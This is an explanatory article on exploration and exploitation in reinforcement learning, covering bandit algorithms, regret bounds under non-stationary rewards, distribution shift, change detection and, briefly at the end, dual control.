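# Exploration, exploitation and robustness to changing environments in optimising agents

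## What exploration, exploitation and distribution shift mean

An agent that learns by trial and error must repeatedly choose between exploration (taking actions to gain information) and exploitation (taking the action it currently estimates to be best). Suppose a courier makes the same delivery every day. In her first week she tries both roads out of town and finds that the north road takes 30 minutes and the south road takes 40, so from then on she drives north. A year later, a new bypass cuts the trip on the south road to 20 minutes. Driving north gives her no information about this change, so she keeps taking the road she believes is fastest and loses ten minutes a day.

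In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such learners, an agent is a system that chooses actions, observes the results and is optimised to collect reward (here, minutes saved). Its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each state. "Always north" and "toss a coin" are both policies. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of the environment with four parts: the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the rewards. What happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The courier's morning choice is about the smallest possible MDP, with one state and two actions. Problems with a single state are called bandit problems, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

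The courier's habit still works, though it is no longer the best option. Over-specialised behaviour is worse because it scores well under the training conditions but fails when an incidental feature of them changes. Suppose she had learned the route as "turn left at the red van", because a red van always stood at the junction. She would make good time until the van moved. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how average scores hide this problem. It describes three hypothetical agents in an environment that drifts further and further from the training conditions. All three average a return of 10, but one starts highest and ends lowest, which suggests that it had fitted itself too closely to its training environment.

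### How an agent decides what to try

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest exploration method. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the action it rates best, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random among all of them. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the courier would drive south on about one day in twenty, adding an average of half a minute a day before the bypass opens. When she picks at random, she ignores everything she knows, so she is as likely to choose a clearly bad road she has tried two hundred times as one she has tried only twice.

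Optimism corrects that. The agent scores each action by the highest value it could plausibly have and takes the top score. In the usual upper-confidence-bound rule, the action at time $t$ is

$$A_t = \arg\max_a \left[ Q_t(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}} \right]$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $c$ sets how much uncertainty counts. The square-root term is large for actions with few trials. It shrinks with each trial and creeps up while the agent does other things.

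Thompson sampling uses randomness to similar effect. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best. For example, it will sometimes choose a road that is probably slower but that it knows little about.

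An entropy bonus rewards the agent for randomness in its policy. The designer adds $\alpha H$ to the reward, where the policy entropy $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ measures how random the choice of action is in a state. For a single repeated choice, the best policy then picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at five minutes, the courier would go south about one day in eight. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) describes exploration from action entropy alone as undirected, and contrasts it with raising state entropy, which measures how evenly an agent's visits spread over states. A robot that moves at random but stays in one corner has high policy entropy and very low state entropy.

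A novelty bonus is an added reward for reaching states the agent has seldom seen. The common form is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. Counting doesn't work in continuous spaces, where no state recurs exactly. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) notes that designers commonly estimate novelty in these spaces from prediction error instead. A state that the agent's model predicts badly is probably one the agent has not seen much.

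None of these devices guarantees that the agent learns anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup the agent picks one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display dark. Play keeps the display running, showing digits and colours generated by a random rule the agent already knows. Under a count-based novelty bonus, every policy that maximises the total bonus over 64 steps or more skips inspection, and so forgoes the observation that would settle whether the alarm will ring, because the display keeps producing varied symbols. Rewards for surprising observations fail on the same machine. The result shows that random or varied behaviour is not the same thing as exploration,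 but it leaves open how often such failures happen in practice, because the environment is purpose-built and the proofs concern ideal policies, not those a real training run would find.

### Why exploration fades

The information gained from trying an uncertain action is useful only if it changes later choices. As an agent's estimates become more certain, another trial is less likely to change its choices, but trying a worse action still loses just as much reward. For example, a trip down the slower road still takes ten extra minutes. In an unchanging environment, an agent should therefore explore a lot early and little later. Regret bounds, which limit the reward lost relative to always choosing the best action, make the right rate of decline precise.

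All five methods normally follow this pattern. Designers lower $\varepsilon$ on a schedule; *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) describes the probability of a random action as "decaying". The optimistic rule's bonus shrinks as the trial count in its denominator grows, and bonuses based on visit counts shrink as those counts rise. The distributions in Thompson sampling narrow with data. The entropy bonus is a partial exception, since a fixed $\alpha$ keeps some randomness permanently. Even so, the policy starts near uniform and concentrates as the estimates separate, and designers often lower $\alpha$ as well.

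The decline can be steep. If the courier follows the optimistic rule with $c$ at ten minutes, and the two roads take exactly 30 and 40 minutes, she takes the south road for the sixth time around day 490, the seventh around day 1,100 and the eighth around day 2,470. If a bypass opens on day 1,101, she doesn't discover it for more than three and a half years. The formula never rules out the south road entirely, but it gives a trip from years ago the same weight as one from yesterday.

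A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places would not necessarily help the courier either. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports an exploration bonus that faded as an agent exhausted the known parts of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, then spiked at around 20 million steps when the agent entered a region it had never seen. The courier has already taken the south road, so a bonus based on her visit count would not rise, whatever the council has built there since.

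She needs a bonus that grows with time. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton tested this with agents that learned a model of a small maze and planned with it. One version received a bonus for each action proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and an otherwise similar version received no bonus. In the experiment closest to the courier's case, only a long path to the goal existed for the first 3,000 steps, and then a shortcut opened while the long path stayed usable. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. In a companion experiment, the short path closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened, and both versions found the new route after about 800 steps.

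An agent that keeps taking its favourite action finds out when that action gets worse, because it runs into the barrier, but it has to try neglected actions to find out whether they have improved. Running into the barrier is not always enough to make an agent adapt. A third agent in the same test, with a different learning rule, earned almost nothing after the short path closed. Exploring also meant that, before the shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus earned reward at a slightly lower rate than it could have, and Sutton concluded that in a static maze it would eventually fall behind the agent without one.

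March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that any system that adapts by feedback will drift towards exploitation, even without a programmed schedule. Returns from exploration are "systematically less certain, more remote in time" than returns from exploitation, so feedback reinforces exploitation faster. The advantage then compounds, because practice at an activity raises its rewards and higher rewards bring more practice. Competence at an inferior activity can grow until the system no longer tries a better one. March concluded that adaptive processes tend to be effective in the short run and self-destructive in the long run.

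March was writing about firms, and he backed his argument with a simulation. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, each of which is either 1 or −1. The members gradually adopt the organisation's official beliefs, while the official beliefs shift towards those of the more accurate members, until everyone agrees. If each feature has a 2 per cent chance of flipping each period, the accuracy of the official beliefs rises at first but then falls to chance, because no dissenters remain to learn from. If the organisation also replaces a tenth of its members each period with newcomers who hold random beliefs, the official beliefs stay moderately accurate. The newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but they help because their beliefs differ. This benefit depends on the model's assumption that the organisation can tell which members are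 right. A single learning agent has no newcomers, so its variety has to come from exploratory actions.

### What can change, and when

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions an agent learned under and those it now faces. The term covers a great deal. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break it down by writing one step of interaction as a product of separate mechanisms:

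$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, o)\,p(s' \mid s, a)\,p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes of the state and $r$ is the reward. A shift occurs when at least one mechanism changes. To test each mechanism separately, Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) in a 30-by-30 grid with obstacles and a target. After 250 episodes, they changed one mechanism while training continued.

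| What changes | Example for the courier | Change in the grid of Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The depot moves across town | The agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom |
| Observations | Someone swaps the road signs | The agent's view slips by one cell in each direction |
| Transitions | The bypass opens | The obstacles start to move |
| Rewards | The employer pays for fuel saved, not minutes | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, and the target pays 1 instead of 10 |
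| Execution of the policy | She rounds travel times to the half hour, so both roads look alike | The software rounds the scores behind each choice |

Whether a change counts as a change in transitions or in rewards depends on how the problem is modelled. The bypass changes transitions if each step is a minute of driving, and rewards if the whole trip is a single action. Variation under a fixed rule is not a shift. For example, obstacles that always move one cell per step are part of the environment, but it would be a shift if they started moving two cells per step.

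Changes also differ in timing. A change can happen between training and deployment, so that the agent meets it all at once, or during operation, while the agent is still acting and learning. Change during operation is called non-stationarity, and the bypass is an example. An environment can also change at both times.

An agent cannot detect some distribution shifts by observation alone. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent begins 70 per cent of its episodes on the left, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later, only 30 per cent of episodes begin on the left, but the camera's picture is now mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70 per cent of the time in both cases. Once it moves, the mirrored motion can reveal the change.

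An agent that is robust to one source of shift may not be robust to another. In published scores for simulated robot-hand tasks, a method called PIE-G lost about 30 per cent of its training performance when the colours of the scene changed drastically, while a rival called SGQN lost about 64 per cent. SGQN was more robust when the camera moved drastically, losing about 43 per cent while PIE-G lost about 81 per cent. A PPO agent that had learned to make a simulated cheetah run lost 84 per cent of its return under noisy observations and 34 per cent under equally noisy actions, although equal amounts of noise need not be equally severe disturbances. Of the changes made to the grid, moving obstacles harmed PPO the most, but DQN recovered from them better than from any other change. The three algorithms differ in much besides how they explore, so the grid results cannot show that exploration caused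 any of the recoveries.

### Three claims about exploration

People who say that exploration makes agents robust may mean any of three things.

They may mean that exploring during training produces a better fixed policy. The argument is that exploration increases coverage, meaning how much of the space of states and actions the agent's experience includes. A courier who drove every street in her first month and then settled on one route knows what to do when a diversion forces her off it, even though she has stopped exploring by then. Any benefit comes from what she had already learned, which would not have included the bypass.

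The claim that exploration makes an agent more robust may mean that a random policy is itself harder to disrupt. If a courier tosses a coin each morning to choose between two roads, a roadblock on one stops only half her deliveries, and a thief cannot predict which road she will take. This requires no learning, because she never has to compare travel times. Theorems support the claim for certain sets of disturbances, but the courier takes the slower road half the time when nothing is wrong.

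Or they may mean that exploring after deployment lets an agent notice change and follow it. The courier didn't do this. She would have had to keep trying the south road and keep revising her estimates, since a trip south that she didn't time would waste ten minutes and teach her nothing.

An experiment can support one of these claims without testing the others. To test a fixed policy, experimenters stop the learning, change the environment and measure how far performance drops. Wibowo and colleagues score this as the difference between the last result before a shift and the first one after it, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions. To test whether an agent adapts to change, experimenters let it keep learning and measure how far and how fast it recovers. However, a neural network that carries a record of its recent interactions can adjust its behaviour within a task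 even when its parameters are frozen. Wibowo and colleagues class this as adaptation because the agent is using experience from after the change.

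## How much to explore when rewards change

An agent that keeps exploring after deployment pays for it continually, whether or not anything changes. Bandit problems are simple enough that one can calculate how much it ought to pay. A multi-armed bandit has $K$ actions, or arms. At each of $T$ steps the agent pulls one arm and receives a random reward, and it learns nothing about what the other arms would have paid. If the arms' mean rewards stay fixed, its expected regret is

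$$R_T = \sum_{i} (\mu^* - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[N_T(i)]$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean reward of arm $i$, $\mu^*$ is the highest of these means and $N_T(i)$ is the number of times the agent pulls arm $i$. Low regret therefore means pulling inferior arms rarely.

When the arms' mean rewards can change, comparing the agent with any single arm is too lenient, because every arm may be bad for half of the run. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, compared the agent with an imaginary player who pulls whichever arm is best at each step. The agent's shortfall against that player is called the dynamic regret, and most of the results below concern it.

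### Why fixed rewards need little exploration

When rewards are fixed, an agent can keep its regret over $T$ steps to the order of $\log T$. Telling two close arms apart takes many pulls, but the chance that the worse arm still has the better average shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls. The agent therefore needs a number of pulls proportional to $\log T$ to reduce that chance to $1/T$, at which point the risk of permanently choosing the worse arm adds about one step's reward to the expected regret. Increasing $T$ from ten thousand to a million raises $\log T$ only from 9.2 to 13.8. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no policy that does reasonably well on every fixed problem can improve on this rate, and the upper-confidence-bound rule attains it.

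The algorithm saves pulls by rarely trying the arms that look worse. If the number of pulls of such an arm grows as $\log t$, the waits between them grow in proportion to the time already elapsed, as the courier's waits between trips south did. An improvement in that arm is therefore likely to come during a very long wait.

### Low regret before a switch, high regret after it

Garivier and Moulines proved that no cleverer rule avoids this. Take any policy and a fixed problem in which arm $K$ is inferior, and suppose the policy pulls that arm $N$ times in all. Cut the $T$ steps into equal blocks, pick one at random, and make arm $K$ the best arm during that block only. The policy can react only to rewards it receives. If the block contains few pulls of arm $K$, those rewards look almost the same as before, so the policy behaves almost as before and loses the difference for most of the block.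 Blocks can be roughly $T/N$ steps long before the policy collects enough evidence to react, so the loss is of order $T/N$. Since $N$ pulls of an inferior arm also cost regret in proportion to $N$, it follows that

$$R_T^{\text{changed}} \;\geq\; C\,\frac{T}{R_T^{\text{fixed}}}$$

where $C$ depends on the reward distributions and not on $T$. (The inequality assumes that the policy pulls arm $K$ more than a handful of times and less than a sizeable share of the time.)

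A policy whose regret is of order $\log T$ in the fixed problem therefore risks regret of order $T/\log T$ in the changed one. No policy can keep its regret below order $\sqrt{T}$ in both problems. Leaving out constants, over a million steps $\log T$ is about 14, $T/\log T$ is about 72,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. An agent that incurs regret near 1,000 in the fixed problem may achieve about the same in the changed one.

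Besides neglecting arms, an agent can be slow to leave an arm that has become worse, as a simulation by Garivier and Moulines illustrates. Over 10,000 steps, arm 1 pays off with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Arm 3 pays off with probability 0.4, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when the probability is 0.9. The standard optimistic rule moved to arm 3 quickly, because its estimate of that arm's value was still very uncertain. After step 5,000 it took a very long time to return to arm 1. Sutton's maze agents ran into a barrier when their preferred route closed, but here the agent only receives lower rewards, which it averages with two thousand steps of high ones. If we ignore the bonus, an agent that had pulled arm 3 on all of those steps would need about 8,000 more pulls to bring the average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 steps remained.

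### The best exploration rate in a simple model

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers, of where the square root comes from. An agent already knows its best arm. It spends a fraction $e$ of its steps checking other arms, and each check costs $D$ in reward, so checking costs $eDT$ over the run. On $S$ occasions, a neglected arm becomes better than the favourite by $D'$. The agent needs $m$ observations to recognise the change. Collecting them takes $m/e$ steps, and it loses $D'$ on each. The total loss is

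$$L(e) = eDT + \frac{S\,m\,D'}{e}$$

The first term rises with $e$ and the second falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$e^* = \sqrt{\frac{S\,m\,D'}{D\,T}}, \qquad L(e^*) = 2\sqrt{S\,m\,D\,D'\,T}$$

With $D = 0.1$, $D' = 0.3$, $m = 20$, $S = 4$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the best rate is about 0.155 and the total loss is about 310.

| Exploration rate | Cost of checking | Steps to notice each change | Cost of four late discoveries | Total loss |
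|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,410 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 400 | 480 | 530 |
| 0.155 | 155 | 129 | 155 | 310 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 40 | 48 | 548 |

With $S = 0$ the second term disappears and the best rate is zero.

In the formula, the best exploration rate depends on $S/T$, the frequency of change. If changes come four times as often, the agent should explore twice as much. If the frequency stays constant as the run gets longer, the best rate is constant too, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If the number of changes is fixed instead, the best rate falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the loss grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the same order as Garivier and Moulines' lower bound. The designer needs only a rough estimate of $S$, because an error by a factor of four doubles or halves the exploration rate, which raises the loss by only a quarter. But if the designer guesses zero, the agent won't explore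 and will never find any of the improvements.

The model breaks down when changes are very frequent. With these numbers and a change every 60 steps, the best exploration rate is 1, so the agent never exploits. The model also treats $m$ as a constant. In practice, the number of observations needed to see a difference of $D'$ through noise is proportional to $1/D'^2$, which makes $mD'$ proportional to $1/D'$. Halving the size of an improvement therefore doubles the reward lost in discovering it, and the agent does better to ignore improvements that are small enough.

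### When changes are many and small

An environment that shifts slightly all the time is therefore harder than one that jumps a few times. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, dropped the count of changes and limited their total size with a variation budget $V$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_t^k - \mu_{t+1}^k\right| \leq V$$

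One jump of 0.5 and fifty steps of 0.01 use the same amount of the variation budget $V$. Besbes and colleagues proved that, with $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, every policy has worst-case dynamic regret of at least order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They also gave an algorithm that achieves this order up to a small factor that depends on the number of arms.

Their argument for the lower bound again uses blocks. In each block of $B$ steps, one arm, drawn afresh at random, has mean $1/2 + \delta$, and every other arm has mean $1/2$. If $\delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{B}$, the agent cannot reliably identify the good arm before the block ends, and nothing it learned in earlier blocks helps. It loses about $B\delta = \sqrt{B}$ per block, or $T/\sqrt{B}$ over the run. Shorter blocks increase the loss but use up the variation budget faster, because the means move by $\delta$ at each of the $T/B$ boundaries. The shortest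 blocks the budget allows have length $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives a loss of $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, leaving out the dependence on $K$.

For a million steps and a budget of 1, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 steps, a gap of 0.01 and regret of order 10,000. In a fixed environment, the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000, even if the arms can be arbitrarily close together. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret, and no policy's average reward approaches that of choosing the best arm at each step.

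Besbes and colleagues traced the extra loss to a second trade-off, between remembering and forgetting. An estimate from many past observations has little random error, but the old observations bias it if the arms' rewards have since changed. Using only a few recent observations reduces that bias but increases the random error. Forgetting also makes the agent less certain, which gives it a reason to explore again.

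### Ways to forget

Discounting shrinks the weight of an observation by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, at every step. The agent then applies the usual optimistic rule with the discounted average and the discounted count

$$N_t(\gamma, i) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-s}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{arm } i \text{ pulled at step } s\}$$

While an arm goes untried, this count decays towards zero and the arm's bonus rises until the agent tries it again. A sliding window instead uses only the last $\tau$ steps.

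If the courier kept a 90-day window, with $c$ still at ten minutes, she would drive south on about three days in every 90. This would take an extra half hour each quarter, and she would find the bypass within three months of its opening instead of years later.

Garivier and Moulines proved that both methods achieve regret of order $\sqrt{ST}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the designer knows the length of the run and the number of changes. For rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 steps and four changes, their formulas give a window of about 300 steps or a discount factor of 0.995, at which an observation from 200 steps ago counts for 37 per cent as much as a new one. In their simulations, the two methods performed almost equally well, and both lost much less time after a change than the standard rule.

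A cruder approach is to restart the algorithm periodically, as Besbes and colleagues do with Rexp3. Rexp3 starts with equal weights on all arms. At each step it chooses an arm with probability roughly proportional to its weight, keeping a small minimum probability for every arm. It divides the reward by the probability of choosing that arm, to compensate for arms it rarely chooses, and increases the arm's weight by a factor exponential in the result. After a fixed number of steps it resets all the weights and starts again. Besbes and colleagues tested it on two arms whose means rose and fell in opposite directions, with a fixed variation budget of 3. Regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the theoretical $T^{0.67}$.

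All three methods need a memory length, and the right length depends on how much the world will change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, put the choice into one expression. For rewards that depend linearly on $d$ features, they derived regret of order

$$wV + \frac{dT}{\sqrt{w}}$$

for a window of $w$ steps. The first term is bias from stale observations, and the second is noise from having too few. If the designer doesn't know $V$, their Bandit-over-Bandit method learns the window length by trial and error. It divides the run into blocks and treats each candidate length as the arm of a second bandit, whose reward is whatever the agent collects during the block. That costs more: the stated order becomes $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 where a known budget of 1 would give 10,000 over a million steps, leaving out $d$. Even the bound for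 a known budget needs care when rewards are linear. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, reported a technical flaw in several published proofs for forgetting methods of this kind, and the corrected bounds are also of order $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

### Detecting changes

An agent can also keep everything it has learned until it has evidence of a change. It still has to explore, because it can only detect changes from the rewards it observes. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built from three interchangeable parts: an ordinary learner for fixed rewards, a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration.

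In each cycle, the agent pulls each arm on a short list once, passes the rewards to the detector, and then lets the learner choose arms for the rest of the cycle. With ten arms on the list and an exploration frequency of 0.05, a cycle lasts 200 steps, of which ten are forced. For each arm, the detector checks every split of the reward history into an earlier and a later part, and raises an alarm if the two means in any split differ by more than noise would explain. After an alarm, the agent erases the histories, resets the learner and begins again. The list can be much shorter than the full set of arms. If rewards are linear in $d$ features, $d$ suitably chosen arms are enough, because any change in the weights alters the mean reward of at least one of them.

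Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that this construction extends the learner's guarantee for fixed rewards to rewards that change abruptly. The extended guarantee holds only if changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the agent to collect evidence between them. In their experiments, the construction outperformed its competitors across nine kinds of bandit problem. They also found that using another bandit algorithm to choose which arms to check could shorten the delay before an alarm, compared with checking the arms in rotation.

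An agent need not explore at a constant rate. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) studies arms whose states evolve by themselves under rules that occasionally change. Its agent explores less and less after each restart, then returns to a high rate when it detects a change. The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KMT\log T}$, where $M$ is the number of stretches between changes.

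Forced exploration becomes unnecessary if all arms change together, because the change then shows up in the arm the agent already prefers. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, used this to avoid the trade-off between low regret in fixed environments and low regret in changing ones. Their agent lets its window grow for as long as the older and newer parts agree, and drops the older part when they differ. It has logarithmic regret when nothing changes and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, under abrupt changes that affect all arms. Garivier and Moulines' lower bound doesn't rule this out, since in their construction only the neglected arm changes. Komiyama and colleagues give the example of factory sensors, whose readings often shift together when the whole plant changes state. *Logarithmic Regret via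 Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) uses a similar property in control engineering to detect a restricted class of changes from the system's ordinary output.

### Not knowing how often things change

Detection methods can adjust their exploration to the number of changes they have found so far. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) did this in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* with ArmSwitch, an algorithm that extends an earlier method by Auer and colleagues. ArmSwitch starts with every arm in a good set and chooses among the good arms at random. It moves an arm to a bad set when the evidence against that arm is strong enough.

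At every step, the agent may also schedule another test of a bad arm. Detecting a difference of size $\delta$ takes a test of length proportional to $1/\delta^2$, so the agent schedules long tests for small differences less often than short tests for large ones. The probability of scheduling a test is proportional to $\sqrt{s/(KT)}$, where $s$ is the number of the current episode. Each time the good set becomes empty, the agent concludes that the best arm has changed and starts a new episode, in which it tests more often. As in the worked model, the rate of testing depends on the square root of the number of changes divided by time, but here the agent counts the changes itself.

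The regret is of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, without advance knowledge of $S$. $S$ counts only changes in which arm is best. Earlier bounds of this kind counted every change in any arm's rewards, so they grew even when a bad arm became slightly worse. In the courier example, roadworks on a third road that was always slower than the other two would not add to $S$.

Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, is intended to be more general. It takes an algorithm designed for fixed rewards, runs copies of it with different planned durations, and always follows the running copy with the shortest planned duration. Short-lived copies are meant to reveal large changes quickly, and long-lived copies to reveal small ones. The stated regret, which requires no advance knowledge of $S$ or $V$, is of order $\min\{\sqrt{ST},\, V^{1/3}T^{2/3}\}$, the best possible under either measure of change.

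In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), Gerogiannis and colleagues report that a recently discovered error invalidates the published proof of that guarantee, and that MASTER's detection thresholds are so high that it never detects a change in runs of practical length. In their simulations, MASTER's regret was two to three times that of an algorithm that restarted at random moments. One combination of a detector with the optimistic rule had far lower regret than random restarts in most settings, but another had higher regret in every setting.

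### What carries over to problems with many states

Every lower bound above applies to MDPs, since a bandit is an MDP with one state. The algorithms are harder to extend to MDPs. Treating each policy as an arm, with its expected reward in an episode as the arm's mean, is inefficient because even a small MDP has an enormous number of policies. An efficient method has to learn about states and actions. An agent must also travel to a state to check whether anything there has changed.

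MASTER was the most ambitious attempt to extend these guarantees to MDPs. Wei and Luo stated the same $\min\{\sqrt{ST}, V^{1/3}T^{2/3}\}$ rate for MDPs that reset after a fixed number of steps. For MDPs that never reset, the agent also had to know the diameter, which is the time needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, or incur an additional loss of order $T^{3/4}$. Because the proof is in doubt, the safer guarantees are older ones that Wei and Luo list for comparison. Mao and colleagues reached the $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate in episodic MDPs when the total amount of change is known. Gajane and colleagues reached $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in MDPs without resets when the number of changes is known. Both results apply to environments small enough to fit in a table. None of the regret bounds here captures the further difficulties that neural networks have after a change.

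### When exploring does not pay

Information can become outdated before the agent can use it. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, give the example of two coins that each pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but at each step there is a 99 per cent chance that a fresh coin of the same kind replaces it. One toss reveals which way the second coin lands, but by the next step that coin has almost certainly been replaced. The agent should therefore always toss the first coin, earning an average of 99 cents a step. Thompson sampling draws "always heads" for the second coin about half the time, tosses it, and earns at most 75 cents a step on average. With many such short-lived coins, only 1 per cent of them always landing heads, it earns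 at most 2 cents. Adding a window, a discount or a change detector doesn't fix this, because these methods improve the agent's estimates but don't change how readily it tries uncertain arms.

In predictive sampling, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, the agent samples a plausible sequence of future rewards, estimates each arm's current reward as if that sequence were certain, and picks the arm with the highest estimate. The second coin's future rewards carry little information about its current reward, so its estimate stays between 0.245 and 0.755 and never exceeds 0.99. When an arm changes slowly, its future rewards are much more informative, so the estimate varies widely and the agent explores. In a fixed environment, the method is the same as Thompson sampling. The agent in the coin examples knows how often the coins are replaced, which a real agent would have to learn.

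Arms that drift steadily are a less extreme case. Chen, Golrezaei and Bouneffouf (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency*, studied arms whose expected reward at each step is $\alpha$ times the previous step's reward, noise included, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They proved that the regret per step never falls to zero. When the two best arms are close, noise may reverse their order before the agent can detect the change. The agent therefore has to keep exploring, but if it explores too much, it gives up reward to learn about differences that will soon vanish.

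The algorithm of Chen and colleagues therefore exploits on at least every other step. It explores an arm only when the arm's estimated deficit is smaller than a multiple of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2 - \alpha^{2(n+1)}}{1-\alpha^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last pulled the arm. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this expression approaches $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, the form of the bonus that helped Sutton's agent find the shortcut. For smaller $\alpha$ it soon levels off, because uncertainty about an arm that keeps returning to its average can only grow so far.

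Exploration can also lose more reward than any discovery would bring. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, modelled a forager on a line of sites, with a known reward of 1 at one end and an unknown larger reward at the other. The forager moves at random with a fixed probability and otherwise heads for the best site it has found. If the distant reward is 2.5 and lies ten steps away, the best exploration rate is zero. Doubling the reward or halving the distance makes some exploration worthwhile. The best rate jumps from zero at a threshold rather than rising smoothly, because a little exploration reduces reward and hardly ever gets the forager to the far end. A longer horizon lowers the threshold, since the forager has more time to benefit from what it finds.

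These figures assume a forager that reaches the far end by a random walk and keeps wandering off after it arrives. An agent that could explore in one direction and then stop would face a lower threshold. Wolfe and Plotkin also cite observations of ants that match the trade-off in bandits. Species that send most of their foragers to the better of two feeders are slow to respond when the poorer one improves, while species that spread their foragers more evenly shift readily.

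Sometimes an agent gets its exploration for free. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, considered an agent that observes a list of features $X$ before each choice, such as a patient's medical record, and whose reward from each arm is linear in those features. A greedy agent always picks the arm that looks best for the present case. If cases vary enough, different arms look best for different patients, and the agent gathers data on each arm without ever choosing against its own estimates. The condition, which Bastani and colleagues call covariate diversity, is that for some constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ and every direction $u$,

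$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \geq 0\}\right]\right) \geq \lambda_0$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In words, however the agent's estimates divide the cases between two arms, the cases on each side still vary in every direction. With two arms, the greedy agent's regret then grows at the best possible rate, which is logarithmic under a standard further assumption. Without the condition, the agent may give up on a good arm for ever, in which case its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

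A designer may not know in advance whether the cases vary enough. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and explores only if they are not. Bastani and colleagues also cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 datasets, in which the greedy method beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. The theorem assumes that each arm's relation to the features stays fixed. If an arm improves, a greedy agent will probably still pull it sometimes because the cases vary. But if the agent averages over its whole history, it could take as long to respond to the improvement as the optimistic rule took to return to arm 1.

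## Probing signals in adaptive control

A greedy agent can learn without exploring if the cases it meets vary enough. In adaptive control, an agent steers a physical system while estimating how that system behaves, and the agent's own policy can remove this variety. Control engineers call the agent a controller, the system a plant and the action an input. They usually minimise a cost instead of maximising reward, so regret here means extra cost relative to the best controller.

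The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control in 1960, because each input both steers a system and reveals how it behaves. When the courier drives an unfamiliar hired van, turning the wheel keeps her on the road and shows her how sharply the van responds. Gentle turns give a smooth ride, but she learns little from them. A dual controller takes both effects into account when choosing an input.

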